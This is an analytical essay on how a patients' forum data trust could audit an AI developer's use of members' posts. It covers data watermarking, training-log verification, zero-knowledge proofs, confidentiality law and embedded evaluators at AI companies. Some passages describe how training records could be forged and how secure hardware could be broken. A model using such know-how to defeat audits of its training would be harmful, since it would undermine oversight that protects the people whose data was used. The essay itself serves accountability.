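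The marker must first get past the developer's filters. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) found that at least one filter caught random strings and repeated templates, but 25 differently worded texts about the same invented fact got past every filter. A patients' forum would be safer inventing a village flower show than a drug, which could end up in a chatbot's medical advice.

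Markers may also survive rewording. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports that its markers remained detectable after full paraphrasing, with a ranking score above 86%. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) guarantees a limit on false alarms for an auditor who can only query the model. However, its experiments cover fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), where each text has more influence than in pretraining.

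The trust could also write two versions of each record and publish one at random, so that it need not withhold anyone's record. *RepoMark* (2025) describes how a data owner can then count how often the model favours the published version. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) use a language model to produce several rewordings, each with a different hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words. They tested this on four sets of questions, each less than 0.001% of the training data of a model with a billion weights. For each set, the chance of seeing such strong results without training on the questions was below one in a thousand. However, some patients would not want a machine to reword an account of their illness, and a rewording that changed a dose could be dangerous.

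All these methods require preparation before the developer collects the text, so they could protect the forum's future posts but not those from the last fifteen years.

### Searching the corpus

With access to the developer's systems, the auditor can search the training data directly for the old posts. Banaei and colleagues ran this kind of search on OLMo 2's training data to make sure that the documents they planned to insert were new to the model. They searched 8.3 tebibytes (about 9 trillion bytes) for shared passages of at least 40 words and had to replace 156 of the planned documents.

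A corpus of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes. A hundred computers, each reading a gigabyte per second, could read it in ten minutes. Matching the text would take longer but would still cost very little compared with training. The search would miss a 25-word post, or one that another model had rewritten. It also can't show that the developer trained on this corpus rather than another.

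### Signed training logs

A log can connect the corpus to the model if the developer starts the log before training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which a program records every training step as it happens. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after the step. The program signs the entry and links it to the previous one, so nobody can change an old entry without breaking the chain. It also reruns a random sample of steps, 1% in the main experiments, to check that the recorded data produces the recorded weights. An auditor with access to the training data can then check whether a given text was in the run.

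Suppose a developer secretly trained on the forum's 2 billion tokens in steps of 10 million and logged them as other data. The log would contain 200 false entries, and rerunning 1% of all steps would have an 87% chance of including at least one. If the developer spread the posts thinly over the whole run, almost any exact rerun of a step could expose the false logging.

For a model with 2 billion weights, the log added up to 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. If the time overhead stayed the same, the log would cost up to $19 million for a $100 million training run, but Liu and Sharma have not tested it on a run near that size. The fast version also depends on a disguised program on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma have to assume that the developer can't copy or alter it. No one can produce such a log for a model that already exists.

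### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince someone else which data produced a model. In a typical version, the developer hands over the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The auditor repeats parts of the training and checks that each part leads from one saved copy to the next. The auditor can also test whether each copy gives unusually high probabilities to the text it was supposedly just trained on, since models briefly overfit to recent training data.

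Repeating 1% of a $100 million training run would cost about $1 million. Storage is also expensive. A saved copy of a trillion-weight model, including what the developer needs to resume training, takes up about 12 terabytes, so a thousand copies would take up 200 times as much space as the corpus.

The overfitting test takes less computation, but Liu and Sharma found that it often misses added data, because a model can overfit to the declared text and still have trained on something else. A developer might also forge the record. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that if one record with a post and another without it both passed the check, the model would seem both to have trained on the post and not to have trained on it. Stricter reruns make forgery harder, but different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor has to allow some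 error.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data used. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the data and weights so that the developer can't swap them later. It then produces a proof, which anyone can check quickly, that the calculation used exactly those data and weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its training data and model, proves that the model was trained on that data, and later answers auditors' queries. The forum's auditor could then get a reliable count of members' posts in the training data without seeing the rest of it.

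These proofs are far too slow for training large models. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself, even though their method changes only a small add-on to the model. If the same ratio held for a full 90-day training run, the proof would take about 250 years on the same hardware. Proving a short fine-tuning run is more practical. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds per step in its faster setting, so 10,000 steps would take about two days. A proof of fine-tuning on members' diaries may therefore be feasible, but it would not cover the data used to train the original model.

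*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove how a model scores a text without proving how the model was trained. The developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor then chooses a text, and the developer proves what score the committed model gives that text. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations takes 131 seconds for 512 tokens. The auditor could use the scores for membership inference without seeing the weights. Testing one 512-token passage for each of the forum's members would take about five months on one chip, or a day and a half on a hundred chips. The scores would be genuine, but they would identify members' posts no more reliably than any other membership test.

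### Secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of which program ran. If the program also records fingerprints of its data, the developer can show what it trained on without giving the auditor access to the corpus. Xia and colleagues describe this approach as fast. It adds to training time rather than multiplying it a thousandfold, although there are few good figures for the largest training runs.

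The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and its design, which is hard to do when the developer has the chips in its own building. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access could read secret keys from such systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Even a genuine statement from the hardware covers only the computers that produced it, so the developer could have done some of the training elsewhere.

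### The completeness problem

If the auditor finds a member's post in the corpus and the logs, the developer can hardly deny having used it. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the post wasn't used, because the developer may have trained on data that it didn't show. Chan and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains first on its own private scrape and then on a trust's data. If it presents only the second part, every step in its record can be genuine even though the record leaves out the scrape.

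In principle, the auditor could rule out hidden training on other data with a record that starts from random weights, which the auditor helped to generate, and ends with the model that customers use. If every step checks out, no other dataset can have changed the weights directly. However, checking every step means repeating the whole training run. An auditor who checks only a sample of the steps can only say that a large amount of hidden training is unlikely.

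Even a complete record would not rule out indirect use. A developer could have an older model that had trained on the forum write a million questions and answers about living with a long-term illness, then train a new model on those. The new corpus might contain no sentences by members, and both the search and the log would correctly show this. To trace the members' influence, the auditor would also need the records of the older model and of any model that had supplied text for it, but developers trained most of those models before anyone kept such logs.

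The limits of an audit are hardest on members who sent deletion requests, because they want proof that their data is absent. The auditor could tell them which corpora, backups and logs it had searched, and what share of the training steps it had rerun. The trustees should also ask a senior manager at the developer to sign a statement that the company used no other data. The statement would not be technical proof, but it would give the trustees grounds to sue if an engineer later contradicted it.

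## Where do duties to members conflict with a developer's security and confidentiality?

An auditor who searches a developer's corpus, reads its logs and questions its engineers will learn things the developer wants to keep secret, often for good reasons. The trustees will want to tell members what the auditor found, and may have a legal duty to do so. If they promise the developer too much secrecy, they may later have to break either that promise or their duty to members.

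### What the trustees owe their members

Delacroix and Lawrence want data trustees to show "undivided loyalty", which would require the trustees to act on what an audit revealed. If the logs showed that the developer had trained on posts after promising to delete them, the trustees would need a good reason to do nothing, such as a better chance of a settlement. They would also have to account to members for how they had used their mandates and the trust's money.

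English law also generally stops trustees from promising an outsider in advance how they will use a discretion, because they have to decide on the facts at the time. They can still sign ordinary contracts, for instance with an auditor. But if they promised never to tell members anything that the developer marked as confidential, they would be agreeing to withhold information before they knew what it was.

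### What the developer has to protect

The developer's most valuable secret is usually the model's weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without its outer filters. Members also have a reason to want the weights kept safe, because a filter may be all that stops the model from repeating their health details.

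Filtering rules and mixing proportions can be trade secrets, but EU and US law protect them only if their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. A developer that let auditors take detailed notes home might weaken its case against a competitor that later copied its methods. Developers also have to keep some security details from attackers, such as which prompts get past their filters.

The corpus also contains the data of many people outside the trust. The GDPR requires the developer to keep their data secure and to share no more of it than necessary, even though the developer scraped it without asking anyone. The developer can therefore object to opening the whole corpus to the trustees. The trustees can largely meet this objection by accepting a search that returns only passages matching their members' posts.

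Finally, the developer will worry about lawsuits. An audit report showing that it had trained on 30,000 patients' posts would give those patients strong evidence against it, and other people suing the developer in the United States could demand a copy. The developer will therefore want the trustees to promise to use the findings only for the audit. Under a similar rule in English courts, a party that receives documents disclosed by the other side in a lawsuit may normally use them only for that lawsuit.

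Such a promise would be awkward for a trust, because if the trust later sued using other evidence, the developer would accuse it of relying on what the auditor had seen. The trustees would do better to agree not to sue for six months while the developer fixed any problem, provided those months did not count towards the legal time limit for a claim. Members could still sue on their own.

### How more access can endanger members

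An audit creates new copies of sensitive information, and more people could lose them. The trust already has a list linking real names to pseudonyms, and the auditor's results would also show which illnesses a model can reveal.

Attackers also target auditors. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for several large developers, disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used up a lot of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive but considered both incidents near-misses. A small firm working for a patients' trust would probably have weaker defences.

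Removing names does not solve the problem. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each user's name. Reporters at the New York Times soon identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. Forum posts are often more revealing. Suppose one person in 2,000 has a certain illness and one in 50 is a teacher. A town of 40,000 would then have about 20 people with the illness and, on average, fewer than one teacher among them. A post that mentions the town, the job and the illness therefore probably identifies its writer, even without a username.

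Litigation can spread data further. In the newspapers' case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, although OpenAI objected that this would harm the privacy of its users, who had no part in the dispute. If a trust sued a developer, the developer could demand the trust's records, so the trustees should keep as few as they can.

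### What the courts have decided about divided duties

#### A solicitor with two clients

In 1990 Ian Hilton, a property developer, agreed to build six flats and sell them to Neil Bromage for £350,000. The same Blackpool law firm, Barker Booth & Eastwood, acted for both men. Getzler (2006) recounts in *Fiduciary Duty* that the firm knew Bromage was a former bankrupt with convictions for fraud, because it had represented him at his trial. According to the Law Gazette, the firm also paid Bromage's deposit, which made him appear to have money. It told Hilton none of this, and the deal failed.

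When Hilton sued, the firm replied that it had owed Bromage confidentiality. The Court of Appeal accepted a version of this argument by reading an unwritten exception for confidential matters into the firm's contract with Hilton. The House of Lords unanimously disagreed in *Hilton v Barker Booth and Eastwood* (2005), because the firm had chosen to act for both men and could not use its duty to one as an excuse for failing the other. The firm owed each client "single-minded loyalty", a phrase quoted in Estates Gazette's *Law lords issue guidance on professional conflicts of interest*.

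By the same reasoning, trustees who sign a non-disclosure agreement can't assume it will protect them from their members' claims. The comparison isn't exact, because the developer would not be the trust's client and the trustees could warn members about the agreement beforehand. CMS's *Potential pitfalls in acting for both sides* explains that clients could not waive the professional rule broken in Hilton's case, even by informed consent. No equivalent rule exists for data trustees, so their members' consent may count for more.

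#### What beneficiaries may see

*Schmidt v Rosewood* (2003) concerned trusts on the Isle of Man that a Russian oil executive had helped to set up. After he died, his son Vadim Schmidt asked to see the trusts' papers. The trustees refused, partly because he would receive some of the money only if they chose to pay him. The Privy Council, the island's highest court of appeal, held that nobody has an automatic right to see trust documents, but that even someone in his position can ask a court for them. The court weighs the interests of beneficiaries, trustees and outsiders, and can limit disclosure or attach conditions.

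Under this approach, a member of the forum could not insist on reading the auditor's full report, and a court would give weight to the developer's need for confidentiality. But the trustees could not guarantee that no member would ever see the report, because a court might order them to disclose it. Any non-disclosure agreement therefore needs an exception for such orders.

#### What a trust deed cannot remove

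In *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), a deed made the trustees of a young woman's farmland liable only for losses they caused by actual fraud. The Court of Appeal upheld the clause and held that it covered even gross negligence. Lord Justice Millett added that a deed cannot remove an irreducible core of duties, because there is no trust if the beneficiaries can enforce nothing against the trustees. The core includes the duty to act honestly and in good faith for the beneficiaries' benefit, which trustees would breach if they were recklessly indifferent to the beneficiaries' interests.

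A deed could therefore excuse trustees who carelessly agreed to a bad confidentiality clause, but not trustees who knew members might be hurt and hid a dangerous finding to stay on good terms with the developer.

### The auditor finds health details in the model

Suppose the forum's trustees have signed a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to reveal any finding without the developer's written consent. Their auditor picks 10,000 members at random, gives the model the opening words of their old posts and records how it continues. For 40 of them, its continuation includes the drug, the dose and some personal detail, and 12 of the 40 would be recognisable to someone who knew them. If the same rate holds for all 100,000 members, about 400 are affected, about 120 of them recognisable.

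The developer may reply that the posts were public, which is a fair point about those still online. But some of the 40 members have deleted theirs, and the model may now be the easiest place to find what they wrote.

#### Telling the developer

The trustees can tell the developer at once, because it is already a party to the agreement, and only the developer can block the replies. The auditor should send the prompts and results over a secure channel.

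The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, is a useful model for when to disclose. Transluce warns developers in advance about security vulnerabilities when this is likely to reduce harm. It defines these vulnerabilities as flaws that people widely agree are undesirable, that attackers could use to cause harm in the near term, and that have a specific and feasible technical fix. It treats most other faults in a model's behaviour as a separate category. Exposure of the health details clearly meets the first criterion and probably the second. The third is harder to meet, because a filter can block the known prompts but leaves the details in the weights. Advance warning still seems right, because publishing the prompts before the developer has a filter would help snoopers more than patients.

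#### Telling the regulator

Under the GDPR, a controller must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected without undue delay. It is unclear whether the auditor's finding counts as a breach, because the GDPR defines a breach as a security failure that leads to, for example, unauthorised disclosure, and the auditor had permission to run the tests. The case for treating the finding as a breach would be much stronger if the developer's logs showed that ordinary users had received the same details.

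Since the developer has an incentive to read this definition narrowly, the trustees should be free to report the finding themselves. The law gives them some protection. In *W v Egdell* (1990), lawyers for a man in a secure hospital asked a psychiatrist for a report, hoping it would support his application for release. The psychiatrist found him dangerous, so the lawyers dropped the application, but the psychiatrist sent the report to the hospital anyway. The Court of Appeal held that he was entitled to do so because the public interest in safety outweighed his duty of confidence. However, the danger in that case was to people's lives, and the psychiatrist had told a responsible authority rather than a newspaper.

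The EU's Trade Secrets Directive also protects people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. The trustees might have to argue in court that either rule covered them, so an express exception in the agreement would be much safer.

#### Telling members

The 40 members have the strongest claim to know, especially the 12 who are recognisable. One of them might want to tell her family about her illness before somebody else does. The trustees are her agents under the mandate, and agents normally have to tell their principals about matters relevant to their task. If an employer extracted her diagnosis from the model and she lost her job as a result, she could sue the trustees for not telling her, and after *Hilton* they could not count on the non-disclosure agreement as a defence.

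Data protection law offers her another route, if she thinks to ask. If the trust keeps the finding in her file, the finding is personal data about her, and the trust is probably its controller. She can then send the trust an access request. The trust would have to consider the developer's trade secrets before answering, but it could hardly refuse to tell her that the model reveals her diagnosis. Confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires, so telling her might not breach the agreement.

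If the developer refused consent, the trustees could also ask a court for directions, as English trustees do when they are unsure whether a step is proper. The judge could hear the application in private, and might let them warn the 40 members but not publish the prompts. The application would cost money and take time, during which the model would remain available to anyone who thought of the right prompt.

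Telling all 100,000 members, however, would amount to telling the public. Somebody would post the message on social media within hours, and strangers would start testing the model. The trustees should tell the other members only after the developer has had a fair chance to install a filter, but they should not let the developer delay indefinitely.

The agreement should have settled all this in advance. The trustees could propose the following timetable:

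| When | Whom the trustees tell | What they say |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | The developer | The prompts, the replies and the posts affected |
| Within three days | The regulator | The finding, and whether the developer has reported it |
| Within a week | The 40 members, starting with the 12 | Which of their details the model reveals, but not the prompts |
| When a filter works, or after 30 days | All members | How many people are affected and what the developer has done |
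| After 90 days | The public | The auditor's report, without members' details or any prompt that still works |

Ninety days is a common limit among researchers who report software flaws. In the meantime, the auditor should test the other 90,000 members' posts.

If the trustees have already signed an agreement without these exceptions and the developer won't give way, they should probably still tell the regulator and the 40 members. The developer could sue them for breach of contract, but a court would be unlikely to make them pay much for discreetly warning patients about their own data.

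### Confidentiality rings and secure rooms

The trustees could avoid part of this problem by choosing carefully who learns the developer's secrets. If a trustee joins a confidentiality ring, she may learn things her members need to know but she has promised not to tell them. If only the trust's lawyer and auditor join, the trustees have to rely on their advice without knowing all the reasons for it.

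English courts are wary of confidentiality rings that shut out the client. In *OnePlus v Mitsubishi* (2020), a dispute over patent licences, the Court of Appeal regarded it as exceptional to withhold important documents from everyone at one of the companies. The court was concerned with a fair trial, which matters less in a voluntary audit. A ring is most useful in a lawsuit, because the judge can change its terms if someone finds something unexpected. Under a private contract, the trustees would have to start a case before they could ask a judge to do this.

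A secure room restricts where people can work as well as who can do the work. For the newspapers' search of its training data, OpenAI provided two virtual machines (computers simulated in software). In November 2024 its engineers erased the search results stored on one of them. The engineers recovered most of the files but not the folder structure or many of the file names, and the newspapers told the court that their experts and lawyers had lost a week's work. The newspapers did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the results deliberately, and OpenAI blamed a settings change they had requested. Whoever was at fault, the trust's auditor should insist on a backup that the developer can't alter.

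A group of book authors suing OpenAI agreed to inspect its training data at the company's office, on a computer with no internet connection. They could not bring recording devices or copy training data into their notes. Such rules protect the developer well, and also protect other people whose data is in the corpus.

For a trust, the rules on what may leave the room matter most. The newspapers could expect their lawyers to use the results in court, but the trust may never bring a case. If nothing can leave without the developer's approval, the auditor might find a deleted post and be unable to tell the woman who wrote it. The trustees should therefore secure a right to take each member's result out of the room, even if the list of websites and the filtering code have to stay there.

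### Query systems and agreed answers

In a query-only environment, the auditor writes a search, the developer's system runs it on the corpus, and the auditor sees only the result. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English patients' GP records, works roughly this way. Researchers write their programs using dummy data, the platform runs them on the real records, and trained staff check the results before releasing them.

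Counts can still reveal information about individual members. If an auditor asks how many forum users in the corpus wrote about lithium, and then how many did so excluding bluekettle72, the difference shows whether she did. One defence is to add random noise to each count. Noise that typically changes a count by about 10 would hardly affect an estimate that the corpus contains posts by 30,000 members. But if bluekettle72 wants to know whether one deleted post is still in the corpus, the true count is 0 or 1, and the noise would hide which it is.

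For the forum, the system should give exact answers about posts covered by a member's mandate and noisy answers about everyone else's. The auditor would also need to submit some test posts for which she already knew the correct answers, because a developer that controls the system could otherwise falsify the results.

Alternatively, an independent auditor could have wide access but give the trust only answers in a form agreed beforehand. For each member's data, she might report "used", "not found in the material searched" or "could not determine". She would keep the developer's secrets to herself, and the trustees would have nothing they had to hide from members.

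The auditor should work for a firm separate from the trust. In *Bolkiah v KPMG* (1998), the accountancy firm KPMG had learned confidential details of a Brunei prince's finances while working for him. It then took on an investigation against his interests and set up an internal barrier between the two teams. The House of Lords was not satisfied that the barrier would work and stopped KPMG from continuing. A developer would have similar doubts about a promise that the trust's technical staff would keep what they learned in an audit from its trustees.

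Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to rely on outside evaluators' opaque judgments about whether humans could lose control of AI, because methods for measuring this risk are not settled and companies do not make claims that an outsider can cleanly check. Her argument is a reason to be cautious about agreed answers. It is weaker for the forum's questions about whether a post was in a corpus and whether a deletion came before a training run, which are matters of fact with fairly settled methods. It is stronger for the question about health details, since the answer depends on which prompts the auditor tried. The trustees should at least ask how many prompts the auditor used, of what kinds, and how often they succeeded.

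A fixed list of answers also prevents the auditor from reporting unexpected findings. While looking for public posts, she might discover that the corpus contains members' private messages stolen from the forum. The agreement should let her report any other serious risk to members. Trustees who deliberately chose narrow questions to avoid bad news could be acting with reckless indifference, which a deed cannot excuse under *Armitage*.

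### Resident evaluators

Since the autumn of 2026, two large developers have let outside evaluators work inside their companies for weeks or months. These evaluators look for dangerous behaviour in models, not misuse of personal data, but the terms they work under suggest what a developer might accept.

#### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions. Сизов's (2026) *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* reports that six people from METR have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's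 own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's authority, because bank examiners have legal powers, while METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation.

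An early test of these terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed in general terms which important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported no redactions that mattered to its conclusions beyond those noted in the text.

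A trust should expect an audit of training data to resemble the later assessment, because it would also concern how a developer builds its models. METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public, though. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Members of a trust could similarly benefit from an independent verdict even if they never saw the evidence.

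#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced a more limited programme with four organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the company offering access to source code, saved copies of models, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and says its access is not "employee-like".

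Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of any non-public information, a much broader category than Anthropic's list. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, it can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

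Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research agreed that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule would be a serious problem for the forum. If an engineer told the auditor that nobody had ever run the program for deleting posts, but the logs were missing and OpenAI would not confirm the statement, the auditor could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

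According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The trustees should accept a delay in publication but not in private warnings to the members affected.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of employee-level access. The criticism is fair, but a trust could manage with less access. The forum's auditor needs the corpus, the logs and a way to test the model, but not most of what an employee can see.

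#### Could residents work for a trust?

Resident evaluators have no duty to the forum's members. The trustees could ask METR to look for the forum's posts, but METR would probably have more urgent work, and the developer might object that the search was outside the agreed scope. Even if METR agreed, it would report to the public, so members would learn whether the developer had used the forum's posts but probably not whether it had used their own.

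Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Trusts could press for a standard that includes checks on deletion requests and memorised health data. They could also publish what access they asked for and did not get, as Transluce does.

### Which arrangement is best for the forum?

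| Arrangement | What members learn | What the developer risks | Does the trustee's duty survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality ring | Advice based on evidence they can't see | A leak by someone in the ring; use of the evidence in court | Yes, if the trustee stays outside and members accept the limits |
| Secure room | Whatever the rules allow out | Little copying, but the auditor remembers what she saw | Only if results about members can leave |
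| Query-only environment | Counts, and exact results for their own posts | Gradual leakage through many queries | Yes, though the trustee depends on the developer's system |
| Agreed answers from an auditor | A short answer to each question | A damaging answer, with few details | Yes, if the auditor can also report unexpected dangers |
| Resident evaluators | Public conclusions, rarely about individuals | Broad access by outsiders, limited by redaction | Yes, because the trustee has promised nothing, but it also learns little |

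The forum would probably do best with an auditor who works in a secure room and gives agreed answers, including a separate result for each member. She could see enough to investigate properly without the trustees holding the developer's secrets. They would need a confidentiality ring only if the audit led to a lawsuit. A query-only environment would be a reasonable second choice if the developer refused to let anyone see the corpus. Cryptographic proofs might eventually reduce how much the auditor has to take on trust.

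### Can members agree in advance to be told less?

Members would have to accept that the trustees and the auditor will not tell them everything. People can agree to this, and sometimes a court will assume that they have. In *Kelly v Cooper* (1993), Kelly, a homeowner in Bermuda, hired an estate agent who was also selling the house next door. A buyer agreed to buy the neighbour's house and then made an offer for Kelly's. The agent did not tell Kelly about the other sale, although Kelly could have used the information to ask for a higher price. The Privy Council found no breach, because it is well known that estate agents act for competing sellers and must keep each one's information confidential.

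The forum's trustees would be somewhere between this estate agent and Hilton's solicitors. They would be closer to the agent if they explain before anyone joins that an audit requires some secrecy, and closer to the solicitors if they sign a strict agreement first and mention it later.

Members could probably agree that the trustees may withhold:

- the developer's filtering rules, sources and security measures;
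- prompts that make the model reveal private details;
- anything about other people in the corpus;
- a finding about the member herself, for a short fixed period, if telling her sooner would increase the danger.

It is much more doubtful whether a member could agree never to learn that a model reveals her diagnosis. The core of duties in *Armitage* is narrow, and Lord Justice Millett did not say that it includes volunteering every important finding. But a member who knows nothing can't enforce the trustees' duties, and trustees who kept quiet about a known danger would struggle to show good faith. British and EU consumer law might also make such a term unenforceable if the mandate counts as a consumer contract. The member could still send an access request to the trust or the developer, because she cannot waive her right to do so.

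A member's consent would also have to be informed, and a line about "appropriate confidentiality" on page nine of the terms would not be enough. The trustees could describe the example of the 40 members to each new member and ask whether she would accept a week's delay if she were one of them.

A majority could not consent for everyone, so if 95,000 members accepted the terms and 5,000 refused, the trustees should leave the 5,000 out of the confidential audit and keep sending ordinary access requests on their behalf. The trustees should also ask members again if another developer demands stricter secrecy, and give them time to leave before the auditor starts work.

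## Who keeps the trustee loyal, and to whom?

The forum's members will have to let their trustees keep some secrets from them, so they depend heavily on the trustees' loyalty. Some American legal scholars would rather impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that hold the data. If that worked, the members might not need trustees.

### Could the developer be the fiduciary?

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, calls a company with this duty an "information fiduciary". His paper *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015) defines one as someone who takes on special duties because of a relationship with another person. Patients have to tell doctors private information and can't easily check what the doctors do with it. Balkin thinks people depend on Google and Facebook in much the same way, so he wants such companies to owe their users care, confidentiality and loyalty. But he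 would limit these duties because, as Delacroix and Lawrence point out, he worried that very broad ones could stop online companies from making any money from the data.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and the law professor David Pozen published the best-known critique of the information fiduciary idea. As summarised for a *Symposium* on their article, their main objection is that Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. A less addictive, more private Facebook would probably earn less from advertising. They also doubt the comparison with doctors, who need private information to treat people, whereas Facebook could run a communications network without tracking anyone. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, they add that the idea could encourage "enervating complacency" about the companies' power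 and distract from stronger regulation.

Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that a company's fiduciary duties to its users are fully consistent with its managers' duties to shareholders, and that he wants competition law reform as well. Tuch makes the legal argument in more detail in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*. The company would owe a duty to its users, while its directors would still owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. In Delaware, where most large American technology companies were incorporated, directors must keep a company within the law even if breaking it would be more profitable. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock already owe fiduciary duties to clients, and nobody thinks this stops their directors from meeting their duties to shareholders.

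Tuch is probably right that the two duties don't contradict each other. But Delacroix and Lawrence object to this model, as they do to Edwards's, because the company has its own interest in the data. They compare the company to a doctor who owns shares in the maker of the drugs she prescribes. Under the strict English rule on profits, a developer that owed members full loyalty would have to hand over whatever it earned from their posts unless they had given informed consent. Legislators could write a milder duty that let the developer keep the money, but it would protect members less than a trustee's duty does.

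A more basic problem is that most of the forum's members are also not the developer's customers. Balkin's 2020 essay proposes extending the duties to anyone whose data a company collects and requiring companies to let regulators inspect their algorithms. In *Data Controllers as Data Fiduciaries*, Wilson and Reid similarly propose making every controller a fiduciary. Either change would help the forum, but the developer would still be reporting on its own conduct unless someone independent checked it.

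Serwin, Richards and colleagues (2026) argue in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* that directors of Delaware companies already have a duty to make sure the company gets its data lawfully and could cope with losing it. Meta, for example, expected to lose about $10 billion of revenue in 2022 after Apple required apps to ask permission before tracking iPhone users. However, directors owe this duty to the company, so a patient whose posts the company had misused could not enforce it.

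The same is true at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people their company affects, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how they do so.

### Who pays the trustee?

Independent trustees have no shareholders to please, but they need money, and whoever provides it may influence them. The Global Solutions Initiative points out that a data trust does not automatically generate revenue.

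Nobody seems to have published a price for auditing a training corpus on behalf of the people in it, but similar work gives a rough idea:

- *A search.* The newspapers' experts spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data. At an assumed $500 an hour, 150 hours would cost $75,000, or 75 cents for each of the forum's 100,000 members.
- *A resident team.* Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. At an assumed $25,000 per person per month, a similar team would cost $600,000, or $6 per member.
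- *A lawsuit.* The New York Times Company reported spending $10.8 million on its generative AI litigation in 2024. This would be $108 per member for a single year.

An audit is therefore cheap if everyone pays for it. But members who don't pay also get most of the benefit, and if only 2% of members contributed, the resident team would cost each contributor $300. The trustees would probably need other sources of money, and each source creates a different temptation to be disloyal.

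| Who pays | What the trustees may be tempted to do | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Members, through fees | Keep members worried so that they renew; neglect those who can't pay | A low fee, with free places |
| Foundations, through grants | Prefer a striking public report to answers for individual members | Several funders, none with a say over findings |
| Companies that license members' data | Discourage deletion; avoid findings that scare off customers | Fixed pay for trustees, and a separate body to sell licences |
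| A litigation funder | Pursue compensation instead of information | A contract that gives the funder no control over settlement |
| The developer | Go easy on the company that will pay for the next audit | Full payment in advance, held by someone else |

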